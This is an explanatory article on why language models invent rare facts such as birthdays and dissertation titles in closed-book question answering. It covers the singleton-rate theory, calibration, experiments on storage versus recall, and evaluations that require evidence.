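# Invented names and dates in closed-book question answering, and how evaluations that require evidence guard against them

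## Closed-book questions and invented answers

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer factual questions without looking anything up. They do this well for facts that appear in many texts. But when asked for an obscure name, date or title, they often produce an *invented answer*, one that is specific and plausible but false, given when the model lacks the fact or cannot recall it.

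Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) open *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with a test they ran in May 2025. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

A model may respond to a question like this in four ways. It may recall the date. It may give a wrong date, as DeepSeek-V3 did three times. It may abstain, which means not giving a specific answer, usually by saying some version of "I don't know". Or it may guess the right date by luck. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, uses only three categories (accurate responses, errors and abstentions), because a lucky guess looks the same as a recalled fact. Lucky guesses rarely matter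 for birthdays, where the chance is 1 in 365, but the chance rises to 1 in 2 for yes/no questions. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) excluded yes/no questions from the factual recall test in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of factuality tests from Google, because a model can guess the answer.

Asking the same question again helps to expose a guess. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts, which suggests that it had no birthday stored, or none that it could retrieve. If one of the dates had been right, anyone who saw only that attempt would have mistaken the guess for recall.

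Models differ widely in how often they abstain. On the FACTS recall test, Gemini 3 Pro declined to answer 1.4% of the questions and GPT-5 mini 67.6%. Both models date from 2025. Newer ones recall more facts, but even the best still have large gaps. On *AA-Omniscience*, Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the top accuracy on the autumn 2026 leaderboard, at 68%. The other 32% includes both wrong answers and abstentions. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first for accuracy and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

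### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. "DEEPSEEK", for example, may reach a model as D, EEP, SEE and K. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a token that means "stop".

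The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose that "03-07" consists of three tokens. Then:

P(03-07 | question) = P(03 | question) × P(- | question, 03) × P(07 | question, 03-)

The prompt fixed the format, so the model will almost certainly write the hyphen. If it has learned nothing about Kalai's birthday, any particular date has a probability of about 1 in 365. But these probabilities add up, so unless the model puts a large share of its probability on "I don't know", it will almost certainly write a date. That date will look as definite as one it had learned.

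The random pick also explains why the next attempt gives a different date. Developers can set the software to take the most probable token every time, but it would then tend to give the same wrong date at every attempt, which readers could more easily mistake for knowledge.

Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of text, whatever procedure it then uses to write. They reject token-by-token generation itself as the cause, since people also produce one word at a time.

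That fitting happens in *pretraining*, the first of two main stages of training. The model predicts each next token in a huge collection of text. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 1/365 gives about 5.9. An algorithm then adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities, to reduce the penalty. The result is a *base model*. Nobody labels the statements in the text as true or false. As OpenAI points out, the training text contains only positive examples of fluent language.

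*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions instead of just continuing a text. Developers train the model further, for instance on sample conversations and ratings of its replies. They also try to train out confident falsehoods, with some success. Kalai and colleagues credit post-training with reducing conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. DeepSeek-V3 had already been through post-training when it gave the three dates.

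### Closed-book and grounded answering

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) introduced the term *closed-book question answering*. Most earlier systems had received an article along with the question, or could search for one. Roberts and colleagues trained models of up to about 11 billion parameters to answer from the question alone. Apart from lucky guesses, such a model's correct answers must come from its *parametric memory*, the information stored in its weights during training.

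In *grounded question answering*, the prompt includes a text, and the answer has to follow from it. Cheng and colleagues use instructions such as "Do not rely on external knowledge or sources." The person asking may want to know what is in a contract, a medical study or a set of reviews, rather than what the model learned about the subject in training.

Skill at one of these tasks doesn't reliably predict skill at the other. In the FACTS results, OpenAI's o3 scored 57% on recall and 36% on grounding, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 31% on recall and 62% on grounding. The models' ranking reverses between the tasks, though the tasks are too different for a comparison of o3's two scores to mean much.

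Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, tested the same models on the same questions with and without evidence in the prompt. They used nanochat, a family of small models whose entire pretraining text is public, and questions whose answers they had located in that text. One model with 2.2 billion parameters correctly answered 28% of a set of Google search questions from memory, and 53% when given an excerpt of about 200 words from a training document that included the answer. On questions written about Wikipedia passages, the same model answered 23% from memory, 59% with an excerpt from its training text, and 78% with the passage the question writers had used. Supplying the evidence helps a great deal, though a model this small can still miss an answer in its prompt.

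### Salience

Whether a model can answer from memory depends heavily on the fact's *salience*, meaning how often the training text mentions it. Einstein's birthday is a high-salience fact. A *low-salience fact* is about a person, place or event that the training text rarely mentions, such as the birthday of someone whose only trace online is an obituary.

When a model's training text is public, researchers can count how many questions it contains answers to. Gu and colleagues searched the 97 million web documents used to train nanochat, took the 100 best matches for each question and kept those that contained the answer as a string of characters. Some of these documents contained the answer string but didn't answer the question. One question asked whom Justin Bieber's song "Love Yourself" is about; the recorded answer was Rihanna, and the search found her name in a sentence about Icelandic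 musicians. To exclude such matches, a second language model checked whether each document answered the question. This check lowered the share of Google search questions with at least one matching document from 73.9% to 66.2%.

They then grouped the questions by the number of documents that passed, from "rare" (1 to 5) to "high" (51 or more). In the larger nanochat models, closed-book accuracy more than doubled from the rare group to the high one. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, showed no such pattern and got almost nothing right in any group. A model with 1.9 billion parameters gave the exact answer to 0.8% of the Google search questions for which the search had found no document with the answer. Some of these correct answers may be lucky guesses, and some may come from documents that the search missed.

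Most companies do not publish their training text, so researchers often use the number of views a subject's Wikipedia page receives to estimate how often the text mentions that subject. Page views correlate only loosely with how much people write about a subject. A minor actor in a current television series may draw more readers than a medieval bishop who appears in hundreds of books. Page views also don't show how widely each fact on the page is repeated. A famous person's page can get millions of views while one fact on it, such as the name of a primary school, appears almost nowhere else.

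Cheng and colleagues instead started from questions that reflect what many users want to know, selected those on the least frequent topics, and kept only the ones that five open-weight models had all failed to answer from memory. Every answer also had to appear in Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly include in their training text. One of the questions is who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan). The answer to a question like that probably appears in a model's training text, though not often.

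### Why names, dates and titles

The answers in the FACTS recall test are mostly things like people, places, dates and numbers, which are also what models typically invent. A model learns from a handful of examples that a birthday consists of a day, a month and perhaps a year, but nothing else in the text determines which day. OpenAI compares this with sorting photographs of pets. With enough labelled examples, a program learns to tell cats from dogs, but no number of examples will teach it to read a pet's birthday off a photo. Spelling, like telling cats from dogs, can be learned from examples, which is why models seldom misspell words even when they get dates wrong.

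Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed the two kinds of learning happening separately. They trained a small model, with 44 million parameters outside its token tables, on biographies of made-up people. Each person had a unique name and six random attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current location. No attribute could be worked out from the others. They tested the model on wordings it had not seen for that person, to check that it had learned the facts rather than memorized the sentences.

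Very early on, the model learned the overall distribution of values, so it put a plausible city after "is a native of". Its progress then stopped, and for a long time it performed about as well as an ideal guesser who knows how common each city is but nothing about any individual. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. The model began to link particular values to particular names only after the plateau ended.

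As soon as the model began to learn facts about the people in its training data, it began to make confident wrong predictions about people who were not in it. It settled on one city instead of spreading its probability across all of them, as an ideal guesser would. It was still less confident about these people than about those it had seen. The experiment used a small model and artificial data, and a commercial chatbot goes through much more training of other kinds. Still, the invented values appeared despite there being no false statements about anyone and no reward for guessing in the experiment.

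Titles have more internal structure than dates, and a model can get much of that structure right. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation:

| Source | Title | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | *Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning* | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | *Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning* | Harvard | 2005 |
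| Llama 4 Scout | *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games* | MIT | 2007 |
| Actual dissertation | *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* | Carnegie Mellon | 2001 |

All three invented titles are plausible and belong to the right field. GPT-4o also named the right university and missed the year by one. The answers were right or close on details that one could infer from knowing roughly who Kalai is, but wrong on the exact words of the title, which are arbitrary. Readers who know the field are at least as likely to be fooled as anyone else, and may be more likely, because the title fits what they know.

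The form of an invented answer gives no warning either. A botched calculation or a garbled sentence often shows that something has gone wrong, but 15 June is a plausible birthday. A vaguer reply, such as "sometime in autumn", would have been true in Kalai's case, but a prompt that requires a day and a month rules it out. Sometimes the subject of the question does not exist. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookshop in Hong Kong, and a model that describes its unique collections of novels. The only good reply is to abstain or to doubt that the shop exists. Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, to estimate how many wrong answers of this general kind to expect from a base model.

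### False answers and unsupported answers

A closed-book question comes with no source text, so its answer can only be checked against facts about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The answer "Haruki Murakami" is false because Jon Fosse won it.

A supplied text adds a second standard for judging answers. An *unsupported answer* is one that the text does not establish, whether or not it is true. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a short news article reports that a company, TechCorp, missed analysts' revenue forecasts. A summary saying that TechCorp beat the forecasts contradicts the article. An answer can also be unsupported without contradicting the text. The article names the chief executive but no other officer, so any name given for the finance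 chief is unsupported.

True answers can fail this test too. Bang and colleagues imagine a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document and the model replies "Paris", the answer is true but unsupported. The document supports "Mars", even though that is false. The same problem can arise in practice when a lawyer asks which date a contract gives, because the lawyer needs that date even if the contract has it wrong.

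Researchers use "hallucination" for both failures. According to Liu and colleagues, the word entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarization then applied it to anything in a summary that the document did not support, true or not. As people began to ask models questions without giving them a document, it came to mean false statements in general. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) labels the two senses separately, using "factuality hallucination" for conflicts with world knowledge and "faithfulness hallucination" for departures from the prompt or the supplied material.

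Others want to narrow the word "hallucination". Bang and colleagues reserve it for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the prompt. If a model names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics because its training data ends in September 2023, they consider the answer outdated rather than a hallucination. Liu and colleagues want each test to specify what it treats as true, what the model can see, and which source takes precedence in a conflict. Under their approach, "Tokyo" would be a hallucination if the test judged answers against the world as it is now. Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods. This is close to "invented answer" but broader, since a model that repeats a popular myth from its training text produces a plausible falsehood without inventing anything.

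## Why training on true text still produces false rare facts

Kalai and colleagues assume that everything in the training text is true, so a model can't copy popular myths or other false answers from it. They then prove that a well-trained base model will still get facts such as birthdays wrong, at a rate one can estimate from the training text.

Their proof connects writing statements with judging whether they are true. A model that writes only true birthdays must, in effect, be able to tell true birthdays from false ones. If nothing in the training text distinguishes them, the model will also write false ones.

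### The Is-It-Valid problem

Kalai and colleagues divide the plausible statements a model could write into a set V of valid statements and a set E of errors, with sizes |V| and |E|. A base model gives each statement a probability, and its error rate, err, is the total probability of the statements in E.

They then set up a test called *Is-It-Valid*, in which the task is to label each statement as valid or as an error. Half of the statements are valid, drawn in the same proportions as in the training text. The other half are errors, each equally likely to be drawn. The share of wrong labels is err_iiv.

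Any language model can do this task by labeling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Each error would have a probability of 1/|E| if the model spread all its probability evenly over the errors.

Suppose a training text mentions 1,000 people's birthdays equally often, and a model has learned 800 of them. If we leave out 29 February, there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, so the threshold is 1/364,000. The model gives each learned birthday a probability of 1/1,000, far above the threshold. For each of the other 200 people, it spreads 1/1,000 evenly over 365 dates, giving each date 1/365,000, just below the threshold. The test therefore labels all the false statements correctly but also labels 200 true ones as errors. Those 200 are a fifth of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%.

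Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any base model,

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures a mismatch between the model and the training text. It is the absolute difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training text those statements make up. In the example both are 80%, so δ is 0 and the bound is 0.2 − 1/364, or about 19.7%. The model's real error rate is slightly higher than the bound. It is 19.9% rather than 20% because the model guesses one in 365 of the unlearned birthdays correctly.

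The factor of 2 arises because half the test is true statements and half is false ones. A false statement above the threshold has a model probability of more than 1/|E| but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. For true statements below the threshold, doubling their share of the test gives their share of the training text. The model must give statements below the threshold the same total probability, to within δ. True statements can account for very little of that probability, since there are at most |V| of them with at most 1/|E| each, so the rest must go to false statements.

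The version with prompts is the same, except that |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt. For birthdays this is 2/364, because the right date and "I don't know" both count as valid.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

A model can avoid all errors if δ is large. In the example, it could state only the 800 birthdays it has learned. It would then give A a probability of 100%, while only 80% of the training text falls in A, so δ would be 0.2 and the bound would drop below zero. The same happens if the model answers "I don't know" about the other 200 people instead of guessing, and the training text contains no such answers.

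Pretraining penalizes both solutions. A fifth of the text is birthdays that such a model gives little or no probability, and the penalty, −log p, grows without limit as p approaches zero. The model can reduce its average penalty by moving some probability from A to the dates it had ruled out, although nearly all of them are false.

Kalai and colleagues express this in a short calculation. They multiply the probability of every statement in A by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. At s = 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, the slope of the average penalty is the model's probability for A minus the share of the text that falls in A. The size of that slope is δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s will lower the penalty, so training isn't finished. This assumes that the model is flexible enough to make roughly this adjustment.

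A small δ is a weak form of *calibration*, which means that the probability a model gives to answers matches how often they are right. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. Calibration doesn't require much knowledge. A forecaster who forecasts the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated, and a model that gives every statement the same probability has a δ of 0.

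Base models seem to be calibrated in practice. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, though the match was worse after post-training. Calibration is harder to check on free answers because a model can word the same answer in many ways, but *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models are also "remarkably calibrated" on the meaning of what they write. That finding covers one kind of calibration, which researchers measure by sampling answers repeatedly.

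### Counting facts that appear once

To calculate the bound for rare facts, we need to know how many facts the language model could not have learned. Kalai and colleagues use a simplified model of *arbitrary facts*. Each prompt, such as a request for one person's birthday, has a single right answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other prompt. The training examples give either the right answer or "I don't know". Some prompts can be more likely to appear than others, so the model allows for some facts being more salient.

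The *singleton rate*, sr, is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once in the training data. Suppose five of ten examples give Einstein's birthday, three give a local politician's, and the other two give the birthdays of two different people. The singleton rate is 2/10, because the denominator is the number of examples, not the number of people. Examples that say "I don't know" count towards the total but can't be singletons.

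The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once in the data. It is a good estimate of the chance that the next example will be about something the data has not covered, which statisticians call the *missing mass*. This works because if one example is removed from the training data, its fact is new to the remaining examples only if it was a singleton. Alan Turing devised this method and I. J. Good published it in 1953, so it is called the Good–Turing estimate.

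For a birthday that is missing from the training data, the data contains no information about the right date. One could even imagine drawing the date after training has finished, as Kalai and colleagues do in their proof. On average, the Is-It-Valid test then does no better than a coin toss on statements about that person. Twice the test's error rate comes to at least the missing mass, or roughly sr. With N training examples, the result is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

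err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. The term with N allows for chance in which facts happened to enter the training data.

They also describe a simple calibrated learner that does nearly as well as the bound allows. It memorizes every answer in the training data. For any other prompt, it says "I don't know" as often as the training distribution does, and otherwise picks an answer at random. With the same 99% probability, its error rate is

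err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√N

where max|E| is the largest number of wrong answers to any prompt. This learner gets every singleton right. Its errors are all about people who are missing from the data, and the singletons only serve to estimate how often such people come up.

For birthdays, every prompt has 364 wrong answers. If the singleton rate is 0.2, the bounds are:

| Training examples (N) | Allowance for chance in the lower bound | Lower bound on err | Upper bound for the simple learner |
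|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 − δ | 0.212 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 − δ | 0.201 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.193 − δ | 0.200 |

With 100 million examples, a calibrated base model must get at least 18% of its responses wrong. With a million, the guaranteed minimum is only about 8%, but this doesn't mean that a model with less data makes fewer mistakes. The singleton rate is 0.2 in both cases, and the simple learner's error rate will probably be close to 20% in both. The minimum is lower because a smaller sample gives a less certain estimate of the missing mass. The allowance for this uncertainty, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, is eight times as large with a million examples as with 100 million. With 100,000 examples it would be 0.33, making the lower bound negative and therefore uninformative.

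The error rate in these formulas is an average over the same mix of prompts as in the training data, which includes famous people whose birthdays the model has learned. Someone who asks only about obscure people should expect a much higher rate.

### The earlier version, and why it leaves book titles out

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a similar bound for a model that writes without a prompt and never abstains. They called facts that appear once "monofacts", so their monofact rate corresponds to the singleton rate. They showed that the rate of false statements is at least the monofact rate minus the model's miscalibration and two smaller terms. One shrinks as the training data grows, and the other is small when false statements greatly outnumber true ones.

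The main example is a sentence about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. Such details may appear in only one post. If half of all posts of this kind contain a fact that appears only once, a calibrated model should invent the details in about half of the ones it writes. Adding "actually never mind, I have no idea" would make an invented post harmless, but people seldom write that, so a model that imitates their posts seldom will either.

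The theory has more trouble explaining why models invent titles of books and articles. Authors and publishers want people to find their work, so a title usually appears in several places, such as a CV, a university page and a few indexes. Kalai and Vempala conclude that the singleton rate for titles should be low and that calibration doesn't force a model to invent them. Yet chatbots are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible reason. A model may also fail to recall a title it has stored.

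Arithmetic falls outside the bound for a different reason: like spelling, it follows rules that a model can learn from examples.

### Do the assumptions hold?

Real facts are sometimes related. For example, a man called Noel is somewhat more likely than others to have a birthday in December. But a hint has to be very strong to make much difference. If it narrowed the choice to 30 equally likely dates, a guess would still be wrong about 97% of the time.

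Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object to Kalai and Vempala's assumption that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. Chemistry has more structure than that, and under this assumption a model would have almost no chance of proposing a new material that turns out to exist. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data makes plausible but neither confirms nor rules out. If each statement on the frontier has an even chance of being true, a model should produce one discovery there for every false statement.

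The assumption of error-free text is less of a problem. Real training text contains wrong birthdays, and a model fitted to it will learn some of them. Kalai and colleagues expect this to raise the error rate, so their lower bound should still hold. They make the same point about their assumption that each fact has only one wording.

Calibration matters more, because developers can change it. Post-training usually makes models less calibrated, and the bound then allows a lower error rate. But Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, used Kalai and Vempala's framework without requiring calibration, and proved that a model that writes statements missing from its training data will, with high probability, write some false ones. They also proved that adding more data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps writing such statements. Their result relies on the assumption, which Uzunoglu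 and colleagues object to, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It also counts a statement as false if the source of the training data would never contain it, even if the statement is true.

### Experiments on the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experiments on the relationship. They started with a bigram model, which chooses each item based only on the one before it. They trained it on 10,000 records from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. By changing how often records repeated, they could set the singleton rate to almost any value.

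As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records the model produced rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This slower rise is compatible with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because the model's miscalibration also grew with the singleton rate.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models again made fewer false statements when the singleton rate was lower. But the exact relationship varied so much with the model and the data that Miao and Kearns advise against using the formula to predict a precise error rate.

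They also deliberately made the models less calibrated. In one run with T5-Small, the smallest of the four, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times each in the last stage of training. The rate of false statements fell by about 40%, although the singleton rate of the original data had not changed. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, repeating examples at the end made the results worse, while repeating them at the start cut false statements by 8% to 10%.

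These rates are for text that the models wrote freely. A model trained many times on some biographies will tend to write about those people, which lowers its error rate without improving its accuracy about anyone else. Someone who asks a closed-book question chooses the person, so the model can't favor the people whose biographies were repeated. When Miao and Kearns prompted T5-Small for particular facts, its error rate stayed roughly the same after the repetition, while ordinary training continued to lower it slowly. Their method therefore helps less with closed-book questions than the 40% figure suggests.

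Uzunoglu and colleagues tested much larger models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has about 20 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. A training example counted as a singleton if no other example used the same combination of elements. With more singletons, the model proposed more new formulas, both right and wrong. The researchers marked a formula as right only if it matched the recorded material exactly, so some formulas marked wrong may describe usable materials.

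When models trained on the same data three or five times instead of once, their calibration got worse as the singleton rate rose, and extra singletons no longer led to more discoveries. This fits the theory, in which the singleton rate predicts a model's behavior only while the model stays calibrated. The experiment doesn't show how well the theory predicts wrong birthdays, because birthdays don't follow patterns the way chemical formulas do.

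*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) measured how often models gave nonexistent codes for terms in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts. Models made up codes slightly more often for rarer concepts, with a correlation of −0.04 between a concept's frequency and its rate of made-up codes. The frequencies came from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, and a condition that is common in hospitals may still have a code number that hardly ever appears in training text. The result is a good reason not to use everyday frequency as a stand-in for frequency in the training data, but it provides little evidence about the singleton rate.

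None of these experiments measures the singleton rate of a commercial model's full pretraining text and compares it with the base model's errors. The evidence supports the direction of the effect in small or fine-tuned models, but it doesn't justify predicting from a 20% singleton rate that a chatbot will get 20% of birthdays wrong.

### Are invented answers inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no training method can eliminate false answers. Their proof uses diagonalization. They list every possible model, counting each stage of its training as a separate entry, and every possible question. They then define the right answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. If the right answer to each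 question also has to differ from the answers of all earlier models, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

The proof is valid, but it constructs the right answers specifically so that the models get them wrong. It gives no reason to think that birthdays, or any other facts people ask about, follow such a pattern. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, add that infinitely many wrong answers need not matter. A model could fail on all of the infinitely many questions longer than a million characters, and no user would notice. They prove that enough good training data can make the probability of a false answer as small as one likes. But because they assume no pattern in the right answers, the data must cover nearly everything people will ask, so the result doesn't help with a birthday that no text records.

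Abstaining helps prevent false answers. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never gives a false answer, so false answers are inevitable only for base models that fit their training text well, a point they also make in OpenAI's post. Vempala said in a talk on this work that post-training could in principle reduce the rate of false answers to zero. Kalai and colleagues blame its failure to do so largely on benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining.

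Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, and that their theorem doesn't apply to a model that can consult an outside source of knowledge. The remaining dispute is mostly about definitions. In their framework each question has exactly one correct output, so "I don't know" is normally wrong, whereas Kalai and colleagues count it as valid. The second definition is more useful for someone who wants to avoid false birthdays.

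It is still hard to build a model that abstains at the right times, because the model has to distinguish the facts it has learned from everything else. A database can look up whether it has an entry, but a language model stores its facts in a limited number of weights, along with grammar and its other knowledge. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, calculated the effect of this limit on memory. They assumed perfect data and counted every statement outside the training data as false, so that a model with enough memory could get everything right.

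A model that must accept every true fact but may wrongly accept a share ε of false statements needs about log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact, provided that true facts are a tiny fraction of plausible statements. Accepting 1% of false statements takes about 7 bits per fact, and accepting one in a million takes about 20. No finite amount of memory brings the share to zero. At 1%, a model asked for the birthday of a person absent from its training text would be unable to distinguish three or four dates in the year from a stored birthday.

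Guo and Li show that, under the usual logarithmic penalty, a model with limited memory does best by staying confident about every true fact and being equally confident about some false ones. They saw this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on the ISBNs of real books. A developer can make such a model stricter about when it answers, but it will then also refuse some questions whose answers it has stored.

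## Facts a model has stored but cannot recall

The singleton-rate bound concerns facts that the training text lacks, but models also make mistakes about facts that it contains. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found that models answered a question correctly more often when more training documents mentioned both its subject and its answer. Gu and colleagues later saw the same pattern in the larger nanochat models. Kandpal and colleagues also found that larger models did better on rare facts, but estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training text.

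Mallen and colleagues (2023) also found that models are less reliable about less popular subjects. Researchers usually took such results to mean that the weights did not contain the rare facts, because the training text had not repeated them enough or the model was too small. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested another explanation, that the weights contain the facts but the model fails to recall them when asked.

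Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish facts a model never learned from facts it has stored but cannot recall. Suppose someone asks a model which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and it names the wrong band instead of Oasis. The model may never have learned where Oasis first played, or it may give the right club when asked where Oasis played its first gig and fail only when the question starts from the club.

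### Separate tests for storage and recall

Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Each fact links two things, in the order the article mentions them. A *direct question* gives the first and asks for the second ("Where did Oasis first play?"), and a *reverse question* does the opposite ("Who first played at the Boardwalk?").

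Each fact has ten questions. Two test storage by recreating the context in which the fact probably appeared in training. In one, the model receives the article up to the word before the answer, typically about 100 words, and has to continue it. For the Scottish band Love and Money, the text stops after "along with bassist", and the correct continuation is "Bobby Paterson". Chatbots don't always continue a text as expected, so the other question gives the same passage and then asks for the bassist's name.

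Four more questions test recall without the article. They consist of a direct question and a reverse question, each worded two ways. The last four are multiple-choice versions of these.

The researchers put every question to 13 models from 2025, eight times with *reasoning* and eight times without. Reasoning, or "thinking", means that the model writes intermediate text before its final answer. This produced about 4.5 million responses, which another language model graded. The grade of a question q is

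g(q) = correct responses / (correct responses + incorrect responses)

This excludes abstentions and partly correct answers, which made up less than 5% of all responses. A model that failed to recall a fact therefore nearly always gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

A model has *stored* a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage questions, without reasoning. (Calderon and colleagues say "encoded".) It *knows* the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. Combining these results gives five profiles:

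| Profile | What the model can do with the Oasis fact |
|---|---|
| Storage failure | It can't complete the article's sentence, and it fails the recall questions even with reasoning |
| Recall failure | It completes the sentence, but fails at least one recall question even with reasoning |
| Direct recall | It completes the sentence and answers all four recall questions without reasoning |
| Recall with reasoning | It completes the sentence, but needs reasoning to answer all four recall questions |
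| Inference without storage | It can't complete the sentence, but with reasoning it answers all four recall questions, perhaps by working the answer out from other facts |

A sixth combination, in which a model recalls a fact without reasoning but fails the storage test, occurred for fewer than 0.5% of facts. Calderon and colleagues attribute it to noise.

### What the models stored and recalled

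The strongest models had stored nearly everything. These are the results for five of the 13, as percentages of the facts:

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with reasoning | Recall failure | Inference without storage | Storage failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
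| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro stored 98% of the facts, and GPT-5 stored 95%. But without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of the facts despite having stored them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%.

Gemma 3 is a family of small open models from Google, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Calderon and colleagues use it to argue that making a model larger increases what it stores but doesn't necessarily improve recall. Recall failures rose from 13% of facts for the smallest model to 32% for the largest, but the largest had also stored about five times as many facts. The share of stored facts that a model recalled directly rose from 6% for the smallest to 47% for the largest, so by that measure recall improved with size too.

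Calderon and colleagues then compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. GPT-5 had stored 91% of the unpopular facts and 98% of the popular ones, a gap of about 8 points. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 53% of the unpopular ones and 78% of the popular ones, a gap of 25 points. The other large models showed the same pattern.

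In the three smallest Gemma models, the storage gap was the larger of the two. The older explanation may therefore have been right about many of the models researchers tested in 2022, and it still fits small ones.

### Questions that run backwards

A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fails to answer with A when given B in a question. Berglund and colleagues (2024) documented this failure and called it the *reversal curse*. A common explanation is that training on "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" teaches a model to produce "the Boardwalk" after "Oasis", but not "Oasis" after "the Boardwalk".

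In WikiProfile, GPT-5 answered the direct questions for 83% of the facts it had stored and the reverse questions for 74%. When it could choose from four options, it scored 86% on direct questions and 91% on reverse ones. Eight of the other 12 models also did better on reverse questions than on direct ones in multiple-choice form. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models link the two things in a fact in both directions, and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

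The multiple-choice results don't settle this, because the options in a reverse question include the name of the band. A model could start from each band in turn and check whether the Boardwalk follows, using only the forward link. The results do show that the model has stored something that helps it pick out the right answer, even when it can't produce that answer unaided.

### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

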